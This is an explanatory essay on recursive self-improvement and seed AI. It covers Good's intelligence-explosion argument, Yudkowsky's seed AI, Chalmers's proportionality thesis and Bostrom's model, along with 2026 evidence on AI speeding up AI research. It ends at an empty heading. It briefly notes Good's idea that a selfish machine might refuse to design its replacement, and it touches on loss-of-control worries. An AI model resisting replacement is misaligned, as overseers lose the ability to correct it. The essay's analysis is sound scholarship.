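# Recursive self-improvement and seed AI: when gains in parts add up to amplification

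## What recursive self-improvement means, and what it does not

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist of AI, popularised the phrase in the 2000s along with "seed AI", his term for a program that starts near or below human ability and rewrites its own design. Nobody then had a system that could attempt it. By 2026 AI companies were passing much of their own development work to AI systems, and the phrase appeared in company reports and the daily press, in claims that ranged widely in strength. Some of those claims are plainly true and others are still open, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers build a model.

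### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. Its core is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm runs the network on huge amounts of text and adjusts the numbers a little at a time so that the network predicts the text better. Developers then train it further, often on coding or mathematics problems where a program can check the answer. The result depends on the algorithms (the design of the network and the procedure for adjusting it), the data, and the training compute (the amount of calculation the developer uses).

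Most of a laboratory's computing goes into models it never releases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. Researchers try a change, often on a small model, and use the results to decide whether to test it at a larger scale. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) describes much of this work as patient repetition, in which researchers change a setting, run the test again and compare the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, run the infrastructure and monitor training. Researchers choose the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The essay reports that Claude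 could already match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but fell well short of them in choosing goals.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Algorithmic efficiency measures this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. For example, Cunningham and colleagues say that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year.

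Algorithms are only one source of growth, though. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates the yearly gain at about 1.5-fold from better hardware, about 2.5-fold from higher spending on hardware and about threefold from algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, a little over half of that growth comes from buying more and better chips, which matters when judging claims that AI itself is responsible for the speed of AI progress.

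Capability is harder to measure than compute. Researchers test models on benchmarks, but new models soon answer nearly every question on a given benchmark correctly, and researchers can then no longer use it to distinguish a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) explains that METR's tasks range from single steps of about a second to problems that take experts eight hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic gives time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve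 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The twelve hours refer to how long a skilled person would take. The model may finish much sooner, and it fails about half of the tasks of that length.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the output of a worker, a team or an organisation, and its size depends heavily on what counts as output. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they were creating with AI, and distinguished this from how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. Suppose AI takes ten minutes to build an interactive data dashboard that would have taken a researcher days by hand. The gain in speed is huge, but the gain in value is much smaller if she would never have bothered to build it herself. Counting code can also overstate uplift. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, notes that eight times as much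 code does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

### Five claims of rising strength

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for at least five claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before it.

1. **An AI system is better at one task.** It writes faster code, say, or tunes an experiment more cleverly. This is a component gain, an improvement in one separable part or skill.
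2. **AI helps to build AI.** Developers put such skills to work on the next model. They did so well before chatbots: Genewein and colleagues mention automated searches for network designs, automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design.
3. **The improved AI is a better improver.** Gains in the parts raise the whole system's ability to produce further gains, which is recursive amplification. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) locates the gap here: AI agents already make training and other products of research more efficient, while the research process behind those products stays as efficient as it was.
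4. **Progress accelerates with no growth in outside inputs.** The rate of progress keeps rising even though the number of researchers and the stock of computing power stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.
5. **Growth runs away.** This is the intelligence explosion. Many writers mean by it any very rapid, escalating growth in capability; Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

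A better improver does not guarantee acceleration, because the next improvement may be harder to find. Suppose each new model makes its laboratory 10% more productive at research, but each model also takes 20% more research to produce than the last. Every model is a better improver than its predecessor, but the wait between models still gets longer.

Acceleration does not guarantee an explosion in the strict sense of infinite capability in finite time. If capability doubles every 12 months, growth is exponential but its rate is constant, so economists would not call it acceleration. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by one, two, three, four and so on), growth speeds up without end, but capability is still finite at every date. If they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, each half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, which is impossible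 for any physical system. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape far earlier, but they say nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

### What follows from a faster kernel

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip developers use to train most large models. *Aster* (2026), a paper on an automated discovery system, points out that almost every large training run relies on highly optimised kernels, so better kernels are useful. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes a system that writes matrix multiplication kernels using language models and reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Its kernels ran 11.4% faster across 1,000 configurations than the auto-tuned library from the GPU maker Nvidia.

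That establishes the most modest claim, that an AI system did better at one task than a library on which expert engineers had spent years. AI helped to build AI only if somebody trained a model with these kernels, which a benchmark cannot show. Even then, the proportion of time saved would be smaller than the headline figure, because a training run includes many other operations. *ScaleFold* (2024), an engineering study of the protein-structure model AlphaFold, found that attention took 34% of each training step. At that share, an 11.4% speed-up in one operation shortens the whole step by about 3.5%.

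Writing the kernel did not change the model that wrote it. For the AI to become a better improver, the developer has to use the saved 3.5% for something, perhaps extra experiments or longer training for the next model, and that next model has to be better at finding improvements.

A test that Anthropic runs on each new Claude model comes closer to recursive self-improvement. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026, so later models are better at one kind of improvement. Anthropic warns that this is not a real-world training speed-up, since the multiple depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. The test also does not show how much the earlier models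 contributed to the skill of the later ones, and the process would be recursive only through that contribution.

Better kernels alone could not sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a kernel already running at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. Further progress would have to come from other algorithms with more room to improve.

### Rival definitions

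Two news reports from 2026 show how much the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" varies. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI that helps speed up AI research. In November, CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reserved it for AI systems that can build more powerful versions of themselves without human intervention. Recursive self-improvement has been going on for years by the Axios definition but has not started by CNA's.

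Favaro and Clark's essay defines recursive self-improvement strictly. For Anthropic, the term means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and the essay states that no such system exists yet. Cunningham and colleagues find the term so inconsistent that they put it aside and study self-sustaining acceleration instead, which they judge by the pace of progress, regardless of who does the work.

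A laboratory can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A laboratory with no human staff would have fully automated its own improvement, but its progress could still slow every year if each advance were harder than the last. A laboratory with a thousand researchers and a fixed stock of chips could progress faster every year because its models kept getting more useful. Its acceleration would sustain itself, even though people still chose the experiments. People who worry about losing control of AI have more reason to watch for full automation, while the pace of progress probably matters more to those who worry about how long society has to adapt.

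The policy debate of November 2026 introduced the terms weak and strong recursion. Under weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron tools helped smiths produce more iron, and railways carried the rails for new lines. Under strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. The distinction matters because evidence of ordinary compounding can be mistaken for evidence of autonomy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, provides good evidence for weak recursion and hardly any for strong recursion. As CNA reported, METR found that the benchmark capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, but that AI could not yet make highly significant,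 fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

"Weak" is an unfortunate word, however, because it describes how much autonomy the AI has, not how fast it improves. A weak recursion could in principle be powerful enough to sustain an acceleration. The word also has a different meaning in an older scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. In Yampolskiy's weak form, a system improves its performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. In his strong form, it improves its ability to improve, which can still happen under human supervision.

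Another marker is Anthropic's policy threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capabilities must advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause. A single doubling of the pace would meet that threshold, even if the pace stayed constant afterwards.

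### What the "self" is

Taken most literally, recursive self-improvement means one program that edits itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it roughly as an AI system taking part in modifying itself, keeping the modifications and running on the revised version from then on. The label "self-improvement" also covers a model that merely revises its own answer before giving it, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates such local improvement, which is lost when the episode ends, from changes that persist and from changes to the procedures that produce future changes. Only changes to those procedures alter how the system improves itself.

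Even for a single program, it is hard to say what the "self" in self-improvement is. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) observes that most of the source code may be new from one generation to the next, and suggests the name "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid this problem. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a version that also avoids it, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still, and no system has to alter itself. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the improver can be a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself, and intend nothing philosophical by the word.

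The wide reading of "self" best fits the companies of 2026, since their models, staff and computing clusters produce new models together. It also makes the claim of self-improvement harder to establish. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that training on automatically checkable problems has made models better at code, but that this does not mean they have advanced in the other ways their own improvement would require. Better coding might be most of what a single coding program needs to improve itself, but it is only one of a laboratory's activities.

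The boundary also determines what counts as an outside input. If it encloses only a program, every engineer who repairs the program is outside help. If it encloses a laboratory, the engineers are inside, and the laboratory was improving itself before it had any useful AI, so the interesting question is how much the models add. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips produce better AI. Those chips are an outside input if the boundary encloses only the research, and part of the loop if it encloses the whole company.

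## From Good's ultraintelligent machine to the seed AI

I. J. Good published versions of his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1959, 1962 and 1965, each starting from a different machine. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the machine is "good enough" to design a better one, though Good did not say how good that is. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), it has the mind of a gifted baby. People educate it, teach it how it is built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the version that later writers quote, it already outdoes people at every kind of thinking.

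### Good's argument, step by step

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he continues, so such a machine could design even better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He needed two sentences for this. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

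1. People build an ultraintelligent machine. (Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine is far better than any person at designing machines.
4. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The second machine is a better designer than the first and can design a third, and so on through many generations.
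6. The generations follow one another fast enough, and each improves enough on the last, for the growth to be explosive.

Step 3 follows from the definition. Step 4 is also fairly secure, because people designed the first machine, and a far better designer should be able to produce a better one. It fails if the machine is only faster than people, so that it reaches in a week the same design that takes them ten years. It also fails if people happened to build the best machine possible, which seems unlikely.

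The same reasoning leads from the second machine to the third, provided that a better machine is always a better designer. But it does not determine how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. J. S. Hall, a writer on AI, makes a related point. If people can build an AI as intelligent as a person, that AI can presumably build another, but it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit.

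Good had noticed some of these gaps. In 1962 he considered whether machine intelligence had a ceiling and called it "odds on" that it did not. He also thought that, once people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, a small percentage increase in cost would give them the baby Newton, but he offered no evidence that genius lies so close to ordinary ability. In a note printed with the essay, an editor added that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time. Good also recognized that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger".

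### What the definition takes for granted

A system might beat every engineer at writing GPU kernels but be about average at analysing experiments and poor at choosing which ones to run. Such a system is not ultraintelligent, so step 3 does not apply to it. Even if Good's reasoning is sound for the machine he defined, we can't use it to draw conclusions about this one.

One could repair the argument by narrowing "all the intellectual activities" to "designing AI systems", since it never uses the machine's superiority at chess or poetry. This is a much weaker demand, and it is close to Good's own wording of 1959. But designing an AI system involves several activities, and a system can be superb at one and useless at another. Anyone who uses the repaired argument has to show either that the system surpasses people at all of these activities or that great strength in some makes up for weakness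 in the rest.

Good evidently thought that machines with only partial abilities could be enormously useful to science without setting off an explosion. He considered machines faster and more accurate at routine calculation, but people more imaginative. In the 1962 essay he described a future in which machines never overcome this limitation. They retrieve information, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it seems uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Good was almost certain that such machines would transform scientific research, but in that future his main hope for explosive progress was specially bred human geniuses.

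Later presentations sometimes blur this. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, quotes Good's definition and then opens its argument by observing that computers surpass human abilities in new ways every year. This supports step 1, because if the list of surpassed abilities keeps growing, it may one day include everything, but it gives no reason to expect anything explosive while the list is incomplete.

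### Yudkowsky's seed

The seed AI starts from much less than Good's machine. In an early mailing-list message, Yudkowsky required only that it be able to understand and rewrite its own source code. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), the draft of a chapter that appeared in 2007, gives the fullest account and defines a seed AI as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

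The chapter treats intelligence as the product of many subsystems that depend on one another, with no single principle behind them. It proposes building crude versions of all the necessary subsystems at once, so that together they form a complete though very stupid mind. Whatever intelligence this mind shows then becomes a tool for improving the subsystems.

This plan depends on source code that somebody designed and that a reader can understand. Yudkowsky explains why by comparing programming with evolution. The genetic code maps 64 three-letter "words" of DNA to 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many words are redundant. Evolution could make a wider range of proteins by giving one of the redundant words a new meaning. But that word already occurs throughout the genome, so the change would wreck the organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment. Evolution works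 through changes that are useful one at a time and cannot coordinate them. A programmer, however, knows what each part is for, so she can replace one part and adjust everything that relies on it.

People cannot redesign their own brains, because nobody can inspect and edit individual neurons. Yudkowsky expected an AI to have access to its own workings, and eventually to use that access better than people could. He compares human programmers to blind painters, because they have no sense organ for code and must reason about it instead. An AI could have such a sense, which he calls a codic modality. It could then perceive the structure of a program roughly as people perceive shapes.

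Legible code would let the AI find a flaw by working out what a part was supposed to do, and predict the effect of a change before making it. The chapter ranks levels of this understanding. At the lowest level, a program rewrites code without changing the method that the code carries out. At the next, it understands what code is for, so it can see that two pieces of code both implement a stack (a store in which the last item in is the first item out), even though one uses an array and the other a linked list. At the highest, it can trace a theory of intelligence down to particular lines of its own source code.

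### Cascades, cycles and recursion

Many processes build on their own results without being recursive in Yudkowsky's sense. He worked out the distinctions in a series of posts in late 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

The simplest case is ordinary optimisation, such as that done by an optimising compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and makes them run faster. The compiler has a fixed set of routines and finishes when these find nothing more to improve. If it processes its own code, the result is a faster compiler with the same routines, which will find the same improvements a little sooner but no new ones.

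A cascade is a series in which one development makes another possible. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of human evolution, in which the ability to model other individuals led to better self-modelling, which supported further changes. MinibearRex's 2012 summary of the post defines a cycle as a process whose completion causes more of the same process. In a nuclear chain reaction, for example, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split further atoms. Cascades and cycles can both produce sudden, dramatic growth, but the underlying mechanism does not improve. Natural selection did not become more effective as it produced more intelligent apes, and neutrons split atoms in the same way throughout a chain reaction.

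In true recursion, whatever makes the improvements is also improved. In an example from another of the 2008 posts, somebody asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming problem, but the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory. It can install the new one and then work on every later problem, including the next improvement to itself, with a better memory.

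Yudkowsky insisted that human history contains nothing like this. People have accumulated knowledge, and they have also improved their methods of acquiring it, of which science is the outstanding case. But all this happened with essentially the same brain. The 2002 chapter calls such a process weakly self-improving: a constant improver acts on a growing store of knowledge whose parts reinforce one another. In a strongly self-improving process the gains also raise the intelligence of the improver. (The weak and strong recursion of the 2026 policy debate are different, since they concern how much the AI does on its own.)

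Yudkowsky also compared recursive self-improvement to compound interest. If a bondholder spends the interest, her total earnings after time *t* are *y* = *mt*, a straight line. If she reinvests it, the rate of growth depends on what she already has, so d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows exponentially. He concluded that a system that feeds its gains back into itself would probably either stall or grow explosively. Steady, moderate growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

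The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Money earning compound interest at a fixed rate grows by the same percentage each period. An explosion would require the interest rate itself to rise as the money accumulated, and the analogy gives no reason why it should. Yudkowsky had been more careful in the 2002 chapter, where he warned that the record of human culture could not show that strong self-improvement would be at least exponential in its early stages or at most exponential in its later ones. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which examines the returns on reinvested intelligence, acknowledges that nobody had formally modelled smarter agencies producing even smarter ones. The 2008 posts therefore made a good case that recursion is a different kind of process from anything in history, but they did not establish how fast it would proceed.

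### How much intelligence the seed needs

In the popular version of the idea, a program needs very little intelligence to start improving itself. *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, describes a program that would probably begin with "minimal intelligence" and reach human ability or beyond by rewriting itself, with no human intervention.

Yudkowsky's own chapter rejects this, calling recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He says that designing an AI as a seed brings no benefit until the AI has some intelligence to use. True recursion comes later still, once the AI has considerable general intelligence and understands how its parts make up the whole. The less intelligent it is, the smaller the parts of itself it can understand, so a young seed AI would work on small components, with simple measures of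 success supplied by its programmers. *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), a mailing-list message about the programme of his earlier document "General Intelligence and Seed AI", puts the stages in the same order. In the first stage, developers reach for general intelligence and self-modification is unintelligent. The system uses general intelligence to modify itself only in the second stage.

The chapter explains why a few improved components would not be enough. When an AI improves one of its components, it joins the programmers as a cause of that component. If the AI later becomes more intelligent for any reason, it can improve the component again. Yudkowsky calls the process by which an AI takes over the causes of its own parts "self-encapsulation". But a second round of improvement need not lead to a third. He expected the knock-on effects to be small compared with the programmers' work while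 the AI had taken over only a few small components.

He divided the relation between programmers and AI into four stages:

| Stage | What the AI contributes | What drives progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Optimises code about as well as an ordinary compiler | The programmers, who gain no noticeable advantage from the AI |
| 2 | Improves a handful of components that it understands | The programmers; the AI's work mainly serves to measure progress |
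| 3 | Does a significant portion of the work | Almost entirely the programmers' creativity |
| 4 | Makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as the programmers | The programmers, who are better at it or have more time for it |

The third stage looks a lot like the situation at frontier laboratories in 2026, where Claude, by Favaro and Clark's account, was much better at running experiments than at choosing goals. In Yudkowsky's scheme, an AI can do much of the work of AI development while people still determine nearly all of the direction of that work. Development would become self-sustaining only at a stage beyond the fourth, when each set of improvements makes the AI clever enough to find the next set without help.

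Yudkowsky did not think, however, that an AI had to match people in general before it could outdo its programmers at something. Compilers already did, because they never get bored and can spend far more effort on low-level code than any person would. He thought an AI with a sense for code might beat people at programming while it was still inferior elsewhere. That prediction fits the uneven abilities of later language models rather well. But he did not think superhuman programming was enough for recursive self-improvement. Skill in one domain would first have to improve the AI's acquired expertise, then its cognitive talents, and finally the computational subsystems beneath them, with each step requiring more intelligence than the last.

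### Does the picture fit deep learning?

A post by Cinera Verinia, listed on the Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* page, asks whether recursive self-improvement is relevant to deep learning at all. The doubt is reasonable, because the systems of the 2020s are not built like the one Yudkowsky had in mind. In 2002 he classed neural networks among AI's standalone tools, which developers could train on many kinds of problem but which were neither complete minds nor a substitute for intelligence. He had more admiration for EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of self-modifying rules of thumb. Good's guess was closer to the systems of the 2020s, since he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". In 1962 he had suggested training a partly random network like a baby, by demonstration and reward.

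A trained network is made up of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote. Training sets them through a vast number of small adjustments made without a plan, a process more like evolution than programming. The weights have no comments explaining their purpose, and no clean boundary separates those that store facts from those used for reasoning. One can often understand a conventional program's code without knowing all the data it will handle, but a network's weights mix code and data together. An AI that inspected its own weights would therefore find little of the legible design on which Yudkowsky's argument relied. It might still learn to edit them, but verifying that an edit improved one ability and left the others intact would be very hard.

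The other half of the objection concerns the resources needed to apply an improvement. A seed AI becomes more intelligent as soon as it rewrites a module and restarts, but a better network design has no effect on a model that already exists. To use the design, a developer usually has to train a successor, which takes large amounts of money, time and computing power, and then find out whether it is any good.

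The reply is that AI developers already improve their systems without reading the weights. They change the readable code that defines the network, the training procedure, the data and the tests. The weights are more like compiler output, which programmers also rarely edit by hand. An AI can therefore leave its own weights alone and improve the process that produces the next model. If the next model is better at improving that process, the recursion involves the whole research pipeline. This is closer to Good's idea than to Yudkowsky's, because Good's machine had to design a successor but didn't need to understand itself line by line.

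I find no flaw in this reply as a defence of the bare possibility of recursion.

It is a much weaker defence of Yudkowsky's expectations about speed, because faster thinking does not shorten the rest of the pipeline. Suppose people need 30 days to devise a better training recipe and the training run takes 90. An AI that devises the recipe in one day shortens the cycle from 120 days to 91, about a quarter.

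Between training runs, a model may write better code, tools and training methods every day for months, but its weights stay constant, so the process is weakly self-improving in Yudkowsky's sense. It becomes strongly self-improving only when a new model takes over the work. AI agents can partly get around this by rewriting their own prompts and tools, which requires no new training run. In a February 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who treated self-modification of this general kind, in which the low-level learning algorithms stay fixed, as a distinct type and gave the human brain as his example.

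The pipeline also doesn't provide the foresight that legible code was supposed to. A model can read every line of the training code and still be unable to predict what the trained network will be able to do. It has to run experiments, which use computing power and sometimes give misleading results.

### What a case from partial abilities must add

Good's definition supplied a designer that was better than people at everything, and Yudkowsky's recursion began in earnest only after general intelligence had arrived. Somebody who argues from AI systems that are better at some parts of AI research has neither starting point, and needs several further premises:

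1. The abilities of the AI, together with whatever people and ordinary software contribute, cover everything that building a better AI requires. Where people supply a missing part, such as the choice of experiments, their pace must not hold back the rest.
2. Separate improvements still help when developers combine them. A laboratory may get its faster kernels, its better data and its new training methods from different projects, and they have to work together in one model.
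3. The resulting model is better at AI research itself, as well as at the tasks on which its developers test it.
4. Somebody can distinguish real improvements from apparent ones, even when AI systems propose them faster than people can check them.
5. A net gain remains after the developer has paid for integration, training runs, checking and failed attempts.
6. The gain from each round is large enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next, and remains so for as many rounds as the claim requires. Good's argument needs this premise too. For self-sustaining acceleration, it must hold with no growth in outside inputs.

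## Whether a smarter designer makes proportionally better designs

Good did not say how much better each new machine would be than the last, and whether one improvement leads to an explosion depends on that amount. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) proposed what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. Chalmers thought this was the most crucial assumption in the argument and probably the best place to attack the argument. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the essay, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

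### How the thesis works

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. This version of the argument is much less dramatic than the popular one. The proportionality thesis supports the last step, from AI+ to AI++.

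Suppose people have an intelligence of 1 and the best machine they can design has 1.1. According to the thesis, that machine's best design is at least 1.1 times as good as theirs, which makes 1.21. The next machine reaches 1.331. At this rate the 49th machine passes 100 times the human level, a multiple Chalmers uses to illustrate superintelligence. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system over about fifty generations to produce this result.

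Besides proportionality, Chalmers's argument requires people to be at what he calls a takeoff point, where they can design something more intelligent than themselves. If the best machine people could design had only 0.9 times their intelligence, then by proportionality that machine could design nothing better than 0.81, and each generation would be less intelligent than the last.

He describes how the thesis might fail if a 10% increase leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. With gains that halve each time, the total levels off about 21% above the start, whereas repeated gains of 10% compound without limit. There are also intermediate cases, in which the gains shrink more slowly than by half. Each case in the table starts at 1 and has a first gain of 10%.

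| Size of each gain compared with the one before | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.59 | 117 | None |
| 99% | 2.49 | 45 | About 17,000 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 50% | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Diminishing returns alone would not refute an intelligence explosion, because improvements could still add up to a 17,000-fold increase if each gain were 1% smaller than the last. The outcome depends on how quickly the gains shrink. The table also counts steps rather than years. Fifty steps would take about a year at one week each, which would count as an explosion, but 250 years at five years each, which is longer than the history of computing.

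Chalmers offers little evidence that design ability would rise in proportion to intelligence. He suggests that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of more than 10%. He says the difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. He adds that a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

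Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it does not guarantee an interesting explosion. The ability that amplifies itself might be programming, for example, and scientific or social abilities might not improve with it. There may also be "defeaters", Chalmers's word for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include wars, resource shortages, laws against building AI+, and an AI+ that lacks the motivation to create a successor. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. Defeaters determine whether anyone makes the next design, not how good that design could be.

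### Optimization power, recalcitrance and reinvestment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the problem differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out the argument, intelligence grows at a rate given by a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance keeps the strength of the improver separate from the difficulty of the problem, whereas the proportionality thesis combines them.

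If an AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance (the difficulty of each further gain) stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps at a modest rate. To get an explosion, Bostrom also assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling a system's intelligence halves the difficulty of gaining each further unit. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

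Yudkowsky called the same issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A system uses its cognitive ability to get better algorithms or more computing power, which gives it more ability to use in the same way. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* begins with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron went on to produce an average of *k* new neutrons. At *k* = 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether the reaction grew depended on *k*, which corresponds to the return on reinvestment, and how fast it grew depended on the length of each cycle.

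For AI, Yudkowsky describes a "fizzle" in which *k* is below 1 and each gain requires exponentially more work than the last. If 1,000 units of work yield a gain equal to their logarithm, the gain is 3 units. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the total gain only to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. With *k* slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy. An explosion requires *k* well above 1 and a short cycle, as when an AI rewrites its software instead of waiting for new chip factories.

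### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are large comes from our own ancestors. Natural selection has no foresight, and it worked in essentially the same way throughout human evolution. If each increase in intelligence had been much harder to reach than the one before, the later increases should have taken far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (Yudkowsky himself labels this comparison "incredibly oversimplified".)

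The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and more thinking brought little further advantage, selection would favour a smaller brain to save energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so improvements in how brains worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may use so much more that they spend more on it in total. Yudkowsky concluded that the returns on thinking had not been diminishing sharply, and that large gains in intelligence had not required exponentially more hardware.

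Evolution improved these brains from outside, at a fairly steady rate. An AI that improved itself would move along the same curve, but its speed would depend on how far it had already come. Yudkowsky calls this "folding in" the curve, which turns steady progress under constant pressure into accelerating progress.

This is reasonable evidence against a fizzle in the range that evolution covered, but it has weaknesses. As Yudkowsky recognises, what is hard for evolution may be easy for an engineer, and vice versa. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody exists to study the record on planets where intelligence never evolved. And the record stops at human intelligence, which is where Good's argument starts. Yudkowsky answers this last problem by arguing that the human mind looks like a poor design with plenty of room for improvement, since most people cannot multiply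 two three-digit numbers in their heads. But that does not show that the improvements are easy to find.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

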